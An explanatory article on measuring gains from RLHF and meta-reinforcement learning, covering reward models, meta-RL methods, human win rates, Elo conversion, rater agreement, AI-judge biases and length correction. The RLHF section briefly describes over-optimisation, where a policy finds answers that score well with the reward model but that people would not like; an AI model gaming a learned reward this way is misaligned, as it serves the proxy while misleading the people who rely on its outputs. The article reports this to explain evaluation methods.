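# Gains from RLHF and meta-reinforcement learning: how they are measured, and the objections to them

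## What the two methods do and what counts as a gain

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. The rule it uses to pick actions is its policy. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is used for goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as giving a helpful answer. People compare outputs, a model learns to predict their choices, and the predictions serve as the reward. In meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), an agent trains on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one from little experience. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT, and developers of leading language models have used it ever since. Meta-RL developed mostly after 2016, in simulated navigation and robotics.

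Papers on both methods report large improvements. Critics reply that the improvements are incremental or overstated, or that they disappear under new conditions. To judge these claims, readers need to know what each method optimises, because a method can improve the quantity it optimises without improving what people wanted from it.

### RLHF in three steps

After pretraining, a language model only continues text. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives a large model the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and the properties of the year 2009 in the Gregorian calendar. The method for turning such a model into an assistant goes back to InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) presented in *Training language models to follow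 instructions with human feedback*.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write example answers to a range of prompts, and the model trains on those examples, still by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Afterwards, it answers questions instead of continuing the text.

In the second step people compare several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, a score. For each pair of answers, training lowers the quantity

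loss = −log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

Here x is the prompt, a is the answer that the person preferred, b is the one they rejected, and r(x, a) and r(x, b) are the reward model's scores for them. σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm. The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which assumes that each item has a hidden strength and treats each observed choice as imperfect evidence of it. Under this model, σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)) is the predicted probability that a person prefers a to b. If the two scores are equal, the prediction is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by two points, the prediction is 88% and the loss drops to 0.13; if it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13. To get more comparisons from each labeller, Ouyang and colleagues asked for rankings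 of four to nine answers and trained on every pair within each ranking, so one ranking of nine gave 36 comparisons.

The reward model's loss depends only on the differences between answers' scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. An average reward of 4.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and the scores of two separately trained reward models have no common zero.

The third step is the reinforcement learning proper. The model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the model's probabilities towards answers that score well. The objective is to maximise

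E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is its starting point (normally the SFT model), x is a prompt from the training set, y is an answer that π produces, and E means the average over such prompts and answers. KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained policy has moved: it is the average, over the answers π gives, of the logarithm of how much likelier each answer is under π than under π₀. It is zero when the two policies agree. The number β sets the price of moving. With β at 0.1, say, an answer that has become a thousand times likelier than it was costs about 0.69 points of reward (0.1 times the logarithm of 1,000), and training will favour it only if its score makes up for that.

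The penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point because the reward model has seen only a limited set of comparisons. A policy optimised hard enough against the reward model can find answers that score well but that people would not like. This is called over-optimisation, and Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at every token to limit it. In ordinary reinforcement learning the reward is a fixed part of the environment, like the score in a game, whereas in RLHF it is a learned stand-in for what people prefer. A rising reward curve therefore shows that the optimisation in the third step worked, but not whether the answers got better.

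Two methods related to RLHF often come up in the same disputes. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same objective as RLHF but trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) still uses reinforcement learning, but the reward comes from an automatic check of correctness, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem matches the known one.

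Current models usually go through several of these stages, which makes it hard to attribute a gain to any one of them. DeepSeek R1, in Lambert's account, alternated between supervised training and reinforcement learning, and its last stage mixed verifiable rewards with reward models for general preferences. When the Allen Institute for AI updated the later training stages of its small model OLMoE Instruct, the model's average score on common benchmarks rose from 35 to 48, but that gain reflects the whole revised recipe and can't be attributed to RLHF alone.

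### Meta-RL: learning to learn from reward

Reinforcement learning is slow, and meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) does the slow part in advance. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot cook that arrives in a customer's kitchen and has to find out where the pots are and how the stove works. If the robot learned all of this from scratch, it would take too long and break too many things. With meta-RL, it first practises in many training kitchens to get better at learning its way around a new one.

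Meta-reinforcement learning has two loops. In the inner loop, the agent gathers experience on one task and adapts its policy to it. The outer loop runs across tasks and changes how the agent adapts, so that later inner loops produce better policies. The tasks come from a distribution, written p(M). They usually share the same possible states and actions but differ in what earns reward or in how the environment responds.

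Beck and colleagues write the objective as an expected return after adaptation, averaged over tasks. In slightly simplified notation, the outer loop maximises

J(θ) = E over tasks M from p(M) of [ G(K) + G(K+1) + … + G(H−1) ]

The symbol θ stands for everything the outer loop can change. The agent gets H attempts, called episodes, at each task. Episodes are numbered from 0, and G(k) is the agent's return in episode k, which is the sum of its rewards, with later ones usually counting a little less. The first K episodes don't count towards the agent's result, so it can use them to explore. With K = 1 and H = 2, there is one practice episode and one that counts. With K = 0, mistakes count from the start, so the agent has to explore more carefully. Scores achieved under different values of K aren't comparable.

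Methods differ mainly in what the inner loop is.

**Gradient-based methods** keep an ordinary learning algorithm in the inner loop and learn a good place to start it from. In MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) the agent begins each task with parameters θ, collects some experience, and takes a step in the direction that improves its return R on that task:

φ = θ + α ∇R(θ)

where φ are the adapted parameters, ∇R(θ) is the gradient (the direction of steepest improvement) and α is the size of the step. It then collects new experience with φ, and the outer loop moves θ in whatever direction would have made the *adapted* policies better. That requires differentiating through the inner step, which is expensive and noisy. Reptile leaves this out. Its update, as it appears in *Meta Reinforcement Learning for Fast Spectrum Sharing in Vehicular Networks* (2023), an application to radio links between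 vehicles, moves θ a little way towards the average of the adapted parameters:

θ ← θ + ε · average over tasks of (φ − θ)/α

with ε as the size of the outer step. A curious consequence follows from putting the two formulas together. If the inner loop takes only one step, (φ − θ)/α is just ∇R(θ), and Reptile becomes plain training on all the tasks at once. Whatever is distinctive about it needs several inner steps, so the line between meta-learning and ordinary training on many tasks can be thin.

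**Recurrent methods** such as RL² have no explicit learning algorithm in the inner loop. The policy contains a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from step to step. At each step the network receives the current situation, the last action and the last reward, and its state persists across all episodes of a task. The outer loop trains the weights by standard reinforcement learning on the total reward over those episodes. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network adapts to a new task only through changes in its internal state.

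**Context-inferring methods** explicitly infer which task the agent is in. The best known, PEARL, was introduced in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019). It summarises the task in a hidden variable z, and the policy chooses actions based on the current state and z. As *Improved Robustness and Safety for Pre-Adaptation of Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes, an agent facing a new task draws z at random from a standard normal distribution and acts for a whole episode as if that guess were right. An inference network then updates the distribution of z based on what happened. Training can reuse stored experience, so it needs less new interaction. According to the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers often compare newer methods with PEARL, so many reported gains in meta-RL are gains over PEARL.

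The choice between families of meta-reinforcement learning methods affects how well a result is likely to generalise to new tasks. Beck and colleagues place gradient-based methods near the general end of a spectrum and recurrent ones near the specialised end. A recurrent robot cook may learn never to touch a hot surface twice, while a gradient-based one may burn itself several times before its estimate of the gradient is good enough. But if neither encountered a stove in training, the gradient-based cook can still learn to use one, given enough data, and the recurrent cook probably can't.

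### Why one set of questions serves both

RLHF and meta-RL both assume that training on rewards in some cases carries over to cases outside the training set. In RLHF, the reward model has to score answers that nobody compared, and the policy has to answer prompts it never trained on. In meta-RL, the adaptation procedure has to work on new tasks. Their weak points differ somewhat, because RLHF depends on a learned proxy for quality, whereas a meta-RL agent usually gets its reward from the environment and depends more on how well the training tasks cover the test tasks.

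Both methods are now also applied to language models. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained a language model to attempt a task several times and write itself a reflection after each failure. The inner loop takes place in the model's context, which grows with each attempt, while the weights stay fixed between attempts.

### What counts as a gain

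A gain is a difference between two systems on a stated measure, over a stated set of tests and for a stated amount of training. The figure is hard to interpret if any of these is missing. Jiang and colleagues, for example, report a gain of 11 percentage points on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They compare the same small model after meta-RL and after ordinary reinforcement learning, by the share of puzzles it solves within a set number of attempts. Both methods used 24 attempts per task for every update. Meta-RL used eight groups of three linked attempts, and ordinary reinforcement learning used 24 independent ones. The amount of computing may still differ, because the later attempts in a group also carry the record of the earlier ones.

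A gain is the difference between a method's result and that of a baseline. Critics who call a gain *incremental* accept the numbers but argue that a stronger or simpler baseline would have come close. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but in only 71% once GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. Since 50% would be a draw, a better prompt alone shrank the margin from 35 points to 21. In meta-RL, the easy baseline is an agent that starts from nothing, which may need hundreds of thousands of interactions where the meta-trained agent needs a handful of episodes. An agent that has already practised on the same training tasks is much harder to beat. The resources each method needs also matter. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that meta-RL needs far more training data than standard learning does, and Lambert puts the data budgets for RLHF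 at $100,000 to $1 million. A baseline that achieves most of the gain with much less data or money is therefore grounds for a serious objection, even if it scores lower.

Critics who call a gain *overstated* object to the measure or to how researchers chose which results to report. The measure may reward something other than quality, such as length. The choice of units may also make a gain look larger, since a rise from 20% to 31% can be reported as 11 percentage points or as a 55 per cent increase. Selection is harder to detect from outside. Results vary with the seed, the random starting value of a run, and Lambert notes that teams train with several seeds to get the best final model. That is sensible engineering but a poor way to measure a method. If scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of five runs will on average be about 1.2 points above the mean, so comparing it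 with a single baseline run would on average show a gain even if the two methods were equally good. Lambert describes published RLHF results as "often noisy and hard to reproduce across multiple settings".

The objection of *poor generalisation* concerns what the tests cover, so it can be correct even when a gain is real, large and honestly measured. In meta-RL, *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021) defines an out-of-distribution task as one that has zero probability in training and a positive probability in testing. A test on new tasks from the training distribution, which matches the objective above, therefore doesn't measure out-of-distribution generalisation. The distinction is less clear for language models, because nobody can list what a pretrained model has already seen. Ouyang and colleagues tested on prompts from users whose data they had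 excluded from training. This guards against memorised prompts, but the test users had come to the same service, mostly wrote in English and asked for much the same kinds of help.

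## Reading a human-preference result

Suppose a paper reports that people preferred a new model's answers 71% of the time. Researchers chose a set of test prompts and had two systems answer each one. Raters saw the two answers side by side, without knowing which system wrote which, and picked the better one. The share of comparisons a system wins is its win rate. This figure therefore depends on who wrote the prompts, who the raters were and what instructions they had, as well as on the two models. The interval around the win rate, usually written as ± a number of percentage points, shows how far chance in the sampling could have moved it.

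Hiding which system wrote each answer is the easy part of a human-preference study. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), which tests whether models act on the values they profess, raters saw two anonymous answers in a spreadsheet, labelled A and B in random order. A private key linked the letters to the systems, and nobody used it until the ratings were in.

Counting is harder because raters often call a tie. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a model before and after reinforcement learning. The trained model won 95 comparisons, tied 35 and lost 20, by majority vote of four AI judges. Its win rate is 63% if only outright wins count, 75% if a tie counts as half a win, and 83% if ties are excluded. All three conventions are in use. *Pseudo-Deliberation* excludes ties and reports the tie rate separately. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*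 (2026), which tests models that question lawyers as a judge would, calculates both a strict win rate and one that gives partial credit for ties. It also treats a disagreement between raters as a tie. The choice hardly affected the ranking in that study, but a reader comparing win rates from two papers should first check that both counted ties the same way.

### From robots to summaries

RLHF in its current form started with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The researchers hid the reward from the agent and asked people to compare clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long. On eight simulated robotics tasks, with 700 comparisons each, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, the results were mixed. The agent beat the standard algorithm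 on the driving game Enduro, where raters rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. On Qbert it never learned to finish the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

Christiano and colleagues trained on human preferences but measured these results with the scores built into games and robotics tasks, not with win rates. Studies of language models often lack that independent check, because people both supply the training signal and grade the result. The 2017 evidence is still limited, since each curve for human feedback comes from a single run, while the curves for the other methods average three or five runs. In the most striking demonstration, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour. The evidence for this is a video, because there was no reward function to test against.

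Summarisation has no built-in score, so in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) measured how often raters preferred a model's summary of a Reddit post to the post author's own. A model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) won 61% of these comparisons after training on human feedback, while a supervised model about ten times its size won 43%. The models trained on feedback had also learned to write longer summaries, which raters may like for their own sake. Adjusting for length lowered these models' win rates against the human summaries by about five percentage points, but the larger one, with 6.7 billion parameters, still won about 65%. Length explained about a third of that model's lead over a supervised model of the same size.

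Stiennon and colleagues selected and monitored their raters carefully, because raters in an earlier project had liked summaries that the researchers thought were poor. They hired people through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling firms, gave them paid training, and kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Before reading a post, raters wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. Most batches also repeated one standard type of comparison, so that the researchers could detect gradual changes in the raters' standards. These steps make the measurement steadier, but they also mean that "better" follows the researchers' definition, which Reddit readers might not share.

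### InstructGPT, figure by figure

Ouyang and colleagues moved from a single task to the requests that OpenAI's customers submitted. Raters preferred their largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to plain GPT-3 85 ± 3% of the time, and to few-shot GPT-3, which had worked examples in its prompt, 71 ± 4% of the time. Raters even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

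The 85% measures the effect of the whole procedure, including the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) that came before any reinforcement learning. InstructGPT's win rate against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model was 73.4 ± 2%, which comes closer to measuring what the preference training added.

Customers had written the test prompts for earlier InstructGPT models. Ouyang and colleagues thought this probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, since people word requests differently for a model that follows instructions. They repeated the test on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results did not change significantly. Two of the researchers also each spent an hour looking for good few-shot prompts for GPT-3, and the study used the one that earned GPT-3 the highest score from the reward model. A longer search might have narrowed the gap with InstructGPT further.

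About 40 contractors rated the outputs, after a screening test that checked, among other things, whether they recognised sensitive content and agreed with the researchers. The same people wrote the example answers, made the comparisons that trained the reward model, and graded the final model. One objection is that InstructGPT had only learned to please these 40 people. To test this, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had produced no training data and taken no screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The researchers also split the original raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of raters they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the left-out group with 69.6%. The small drop suggests that the models had mostly learned preferences the raters shared.

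That answers the objection only for people like the original raters, because the second group came from the same suppliers. Neither group had written the prompts, so both had to guess what the customer wanted.

A high win rate on customers' prompts doesn't guarantee an improvement on every quality people might want. Raters found invented content in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's on closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a given text, where an answer should contain only information from the input. InstructGPT showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer, but had no such advantage without that request. The training also somewhat reduced accuracy on academic benchmarks. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size on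 TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, although raters preferred its answers to customers' prompts over those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger.

### Win rates as Elo points

Win rates against different opponents are hard to compare, so researchers often convert them to Elo points, a scale from chess. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) does this for an early assistant from the AI company Anthropic. Raters chatted with two models at once and recorded which gave the better reply at every turn, so they were judging answers to their own questions, which InstructGPT's raters could not do. In one test, raters compared the final model's answers with those of professional writers playing the assistant, and preferred the model about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues advise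 caution with that figure and don't take it to represent performance on real-world tasks.

If p is the win rate, the lead in Elo points is

lead = 400 · log₁₀( p / (1 − p) )

A 50% win rate corresponds to an Elo difference of zero, and every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten. This is the Bradley-Terry model in different units, so a one-point lead in a reward model's score corresponds to about 174 Elo points. The 57% win rate against professional writers corresponds to a lead of 49 Elo points.

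InstructGPT's 85% win rate against plain GPT-3 converts to a lead of about 301 Elo points, and its 71% win rate against few-shot GPT-3 converts to about 156. By this measure, the few-shot prompt closes about 145 of the 301 points, nearly half the gap, without any training. Given the margins of error on the two win rates, that share could be anywhere from about 35% to a little over 60%.

The subtraction assumes that InstructGPT's lead over plain GPT-3 equals its lead over prompted GPT-3 plus prompted GPT-3's lead over plain GPT-3. That would be true if each system had one fixed strength on every prompt and for every rater. The subtraction also implies that prompted GPT-3 would beat plain GPT-3 in about 70% of direct comparisons.

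Other results for InstructGPT can test the assumption. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on each of two public collections of language tasks, T0 and FLAN. They compared these two models and InstructGPT with the same SFT model, and also compared InstructGPT directly with each of the two. The predictions below add up the Elo leads from the comparisons with the SFT model.

| GPT-3 fine-tuned on | Its win rate against the SFT model | InstructGPT's predicted win rate against it | InstructGPT's observed win rate against it |
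|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | 26.8 ± 2% | 88% | 79 ± 4% |
| FLAN | 29.8 ± 2% | 87% | 78 ± 4% |

Both predictions are about nine points too high, which is more than sampling error can easily explain. A mix of prompts that separate the systems and prompts that don't can produce such a gap. For example, if any two systems do equally well on half of all prompts, raters in effect toss a coin on those. If A beats B 90% of the time on the other half, and B beats C 90% of the time, then overall A beats B in 70% of comparisons and B beats C in 70%. Adding the Elo leads predicts that A will beat C in 84%. The true figure is 74%, because the coin-toss prompts keep every win rate below 75%, however good A is. Additivity also fails if raters attend to different things in different pairs, such as accuracy in one and tone in another.

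If the comparisons with GPT-3 followed the same pattern, prompted GPT-3 would lead plain GPT-3 by more than 145 points, and "nearly half" would understate the prompt's effect. A direct comparison between the two would show whether this is the case.

### How much the interval covers

For n independent comparisons, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

With 1,000 comparisons and a win rate near 50%, the 95% margin is about ±3 points, so a win rate of 52% is compatible with a draw. Halving the margin takes four times as many comparisons. InstructGPT's margins, ±3 at 85% and ±4 at 71%, are what about 500 independent comparisons would give. Papers also differ in what their error bars show. The InstructGPT paper (Ouyang and colleagues) gives 95% intervals, while Stiennon and colleagues show one standard error, which has to be roughly doubled for comparison.

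The formula assumes independent ratings, and human ratings are rarely independent. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all their rankings and treated each pair as a separate example, the reward model overfitted, because pairs from the same ranking contained much of the same information. A similar problem arises when each rater makes many comparisons. Suppose 40 raters judge 25 pairs each, and the judgements of any one rater have a correlation of only 0.05, for example because some people always lean towards the longer answer. The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2. The 1,000 comparisons give the same precision as about 455 independent ones, and the margin of error widens from 3.1 to 4.6 points.

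Even a correct confidence interval covers only the random variation from sampling similar prompts and raters. It doesn't account for a different kind of customer, or for a second training run that turns out worse.

### What 73% agreement means

Pairs of InstructGPT's original raters agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, and pairs in the second group agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. In Stiennon and colleagues' main evaluation, agreement was 73%. Raters choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. An agreement rate of 73% doesn't mean that 27% of the judgements were wrong, and it doesn't cap a believable win rate at 73%.

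Suppose that one answer in each pair is better and that each rater independently picks it with probability q. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 73% then corresponds to a q of 84%, and a majority of three such raters would be right 93% of the time. Suppose instead that raters always agree on the easy pairs and choose at random on the rest. Extra raters then don't help, because neither answer in a disputed pair is better.

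When Stiennon and colleagues replaced one rater's choice with the majority of three, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. It would have risen to about 78% if the disagreements came from independent slips, and not at all if they came from pure coin-tossing. The researchers agreed with one another 73 ± 4% of the time on one set of comparisons, but about 95% of the time on cases they had discussed. So a good part of the disagreement seems to come from oversight rather than taste, although people in a discussion may also just give in.

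Raters' random slips push a win rate towards 50%, making a real gain look smaller. If every rater slipped 16% of the time, an observed 71% would correspond to about 81% without slips. The same correction would raise InstructGPT's 85% to an impossible figure above 100%, so raters must slip less often when the difference is plain. Stiennon and colleagues did find that agreement between raters and researchers ranged from about 65% to about 85%, depending on the rater and the difficulty of the pair.

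We also can't infer much about the size of a gain from how often raters agree. If raters agree 73% of the time about which of two systems' answers is better, one system's win rate could be 50% or as high as 84%. It is 50% if the systems are equally good overall, each better on half of the prompts, and 84% if raters split 84 to 16 in favour of the same system on every prompt.

The bigger worry is an error that raters share, because measuring agreement doesn't reveal it. Bai and colleagues did not expect their raters to do much fact-checking, and found that they often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. If two raters both fail to check the links, they can agree on the same bad answer. A high agreement rate may also partly reflect how researchers chose their raters. Bai and colleagues agreed with their raters only about 63% of the time, which is lower than in the OpenAI studies.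 But OpenAI's researchers had selected raters partly for agreeing with them, whereas Bai and colleagues had selected theirs mainly for writing well and holding interesting conversations.

### Human comparisons since 2025

Newer studies still use human comparisons. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025), which tests models that respond by building a small interactive page, used 428 raters from the survey platform Prolific. Three raters compared each pair of responses overall and on seven separate qualities. They could call a tie, and the majority decided. InstructGPT used about 40 trained contractors who stayed in close contact with the researchers, and most comparisons had only one rater because of cost. Using more raters makes the result depend less on any one person's habits, and taking the majority of three votes corrects some mistakes. But all 428 raters were native English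 speakers in the United States with at least a bachelor's degree, so they weren't a cross-section of users.

The Prolific raters' agreement was 0.525 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This can't be compared directly with a raw agreement of 73%, which isn't corrected for chance. If two choices are equally common, 73% raw agreement corresponds to about 0.46 on a chance-corrected scale, so the two studies may have found similar levels of agreement.

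Large developers also publish human comparisons, often split into wins, ties and losses. Apple said its 2025 models "match or surpass" open models of similar size in public benchmarks and human evaluations. The Decoder's *Apple's new AI benchmarks show its models still lag behind leaders* reports that in image understanding, Apple's server model won fewer than half of its comparisons with Qwen-2.5-VL-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Both statements can be true, because when ties are possible, a system can win fewer than half of its comparisons and still win more than its opponent. Readers therefore need the numbers of wins, ties and losses.

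In some recent work, the main result no longer comes from human raters. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* relied on AI judges and used three non-expert raters, recruited in-house, only for a small check on the judges. The raters worked blind and saw the answers in random order, but the paper states that this check wasn't meant as a statistically powered evaluation.

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate longer pieces of generated text. The papers cover much more than RLHF, but they show how careful studies in the field normally are. Among those that gave the numbers, the median was three raters and 170 samples. Only 46% reported how far raters agreed, and 9% reported any statistical measures such as intervals. None had worked out in advance how many samples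 it needed.

With 170 independent comparisons, the margin of error near 50% is about 7.5 points, so an observed win rate of 57% is compatible with a draw. A study needs about 780 comparisons to have an 80% chance of telling a true win rate of 55% from a draw, and more if the same few raters make them all.

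## Automatic judges and public leaderboards

Few developers can afford 780 human comparisons for every version of a model, so many now have a language model compare the answers (an AI judge) or submit their models to a public website where volunteers vote. Both methods provide far more comparisons than a team of hired raters, which shrinks the margin of error. But a larger sample doesn't remove a bias that all the comparisons share, and it doesn't show how many versions a developer tried before publishing one.

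AlpacaEval, a widely used automatic test, has an AI judge compare a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. *RainbowPO* (2024), a preference-training paper that uses the test, reports that AlpacaEval's developers validated it against 20,000 human annotations. AI judges are attractive because they are cheap. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) paid between $0.31 and $7.28 per 1,000 verdicts from five 2026 language models.

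AI judges agree with people fairly often. GPT-4 agreed with them more than 80% of the time in the study that introduced MT-Bench, a set of comparisons with human verdicts. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five later models on 400 of these comparisons. The models agreed with people 58% to 66% of the time with a simple prompt, and the best combination of model and prompt reached 71%. Soumik counted a tie as a third possible verdict, which makes agreement harder, so the lower figures don't show that judges have become worse.

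### How votes become a score

The best-known public leaderboard is Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and later became LMArena. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one or declare a tie. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the site, reports that it had collected about three million votes by 2025.

The Arena scores models by fitting the Bradley-Terry model, which also underlies reward models, to the recorded votes. The fit adjusts all the scores together to make those votes as probable as possible. A plain average of wins would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents. The scores use the same scale as Elo points, so a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 50-point lead about 57%. For a model that meets evenly matched opponents, Singh and colleagues put the standard error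 of its score at about 347/√n points after n votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes.

The method can rank two models that were never compared directly, provided that they are linked through comparisons with other models and the kind of prompt stays the same. But on the Arena, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped receiving votes by spring 2025. Singh and colleagues simulated both changes with four models whose strengths differed between two kinds of task. When the mix of tasks shifted and one model dropped out halfway, the final ranking differed from the ranking when all four stayed. An old model's score may therefore be a poor baseline for a new one.

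### What sways an AI judge

A judge's bias inflates a gain only if training has changed the feature the judge favors. A preference for length or formatting doesn't affect the comparison if two systems write equally long answers in the same format, but RLHF often changes both length and format.

Soumik measured how formatting affects automatic judges by giving them pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, with features such as headings and bullet points. The bias score b is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3-70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate for markdown is (1 + b)/2. So if training taught a model only to use markdown, four of these five judges would give it a win rate of 70% to 88% over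 its earlier version.

People may also find markdown easier to read, which would make part of that preference legitimate. In a very small human sample, two annotators judged 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while the same four automatic judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The effect should be weaker on ordinary pairs, where the judge can also weigh differences in content.

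The best-known problem with automatic judges used to be their sensitivity to the order of the answers. Lukassen and colleagues measured the share of verdicts that changed when they swapped the two answers, then subtracted the share that changed when they sent the same prompt again. The difference was 37 and 21 percentage points for two judges from 2024, and at most 6 points for five judges from 2026. Soumik found almost no order bias in GPT-4o, one of the two older judges, but used a different test. Soumik gave the judge pairs of identical answers and let it declare a tie instead of choosing, whereas Lukassen and colleagues used different answers and asked for a winner.

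A common remedy for position bias is to show the judge each pair of answers in both orders and record a tie if its verdicts disagree. In Soumik's tests, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 63.5% to 68.2%. But on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer is superficially appealing, it cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 73% to 62% because it turned correct verdicts into ties.

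Newer judges are still as sensitive as older ones to some features of an answer. Lukassen and colleagues rewrote answers in an emotional tone, padded them, or added invented citations. Tone and citations affected the 2026 judges at least as strongly as the 2024 ones. On questions where both answers were correct but one was clearer, changes in tone and padding cut the 2026 judges' accuracy from 94–98% to 77–84%. Some of these reactions may be reasonable. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the emotional versions and may have made them less clear, and penalizing an invented citation isn't necessarily a mistake.

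Cheaper judges may also bring back old problems. Typed decision models return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text, and the eight that Lukassen and colleagues tested cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language-model judges. All eight were biased by the order in which the answers appeared. When the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, the language model Qwen3.8-27B changed 6% of its verdicts, while two decision models built on it changed 26% and 27%. Such a cue can also shift the probability without changing the verdict, which matters if developers use the probability as a reward in training.

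Judges may also favour their own output. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tests judges that read images as well as text, found that they tended to score their own answers higher. This is harder to interpret than an order effect, because a judge's own answers may really be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points to earlier work in which simple score differences mixed this bias with real differences in quality. To separate them, researchers need tasks with checkable answers or human verdicts on the same pairs.

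### Correcting for length

Reward models often favour longer answers, so training against them can make answers longer. Singhal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that longer outputs accounted for much of the rise in reward on three open preference datasets, and that RLHF with a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement over the starting model. They studied early open reward models, and length may account for a different share of the gain in other RLHF systems. In Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, it explained only about a third of the RLHF model's lead.

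The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, introduced in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), tries to estimate the win rate a model would have if its answers were as long as the baseline's. As RainbowPO explains, it fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, using the model, the instruction and the difference in length. In simplified form,

P(judge prefers the model's answer) = σ( q + h + s·d )

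where q is the model's general advantage, h is an adjustment for the instruction, d is the difference in length and s is how strongly verdicts follow length. The corrected win rate is the average of σ(q + h) over all instructions, with d set to zero.

Suppose q is 0.2, h is zero, and the model's answers are long enough for s·d to equal 0.5. The raw win rate is σ(0.7), or 67%, and the corrected one is σ(0.2), or 55%. Removing those 12 points is right if the extra length is padding, but they are real improvement if the extra text supplies a missing step in a proof or a warning that the reader needed. The regression can't distinguish these cases because it measures how many words an answer has, not what they add.

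Soumik tested both situations. In one set of pairs, the longer answer added elaboration but no new facts. Llama 3.3-70B and the two Gemini models preferred it, with bias scores from 0.24 to 0.44, while GPT-4o was nearly neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter answer. In the other set, the shorter answer was the complete answer cut to about 40% of its length, and the judges chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. A length correction would treat some of those correct verdicts as bias.

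The correction can also err in the other direction. Lukassen and colleagues found that all five judges in their 2026 study marked down padded answers. With such a judge, s can be negative, and setting d to zero then raises a long-winded model's win rate by removing a penalty it deserved.

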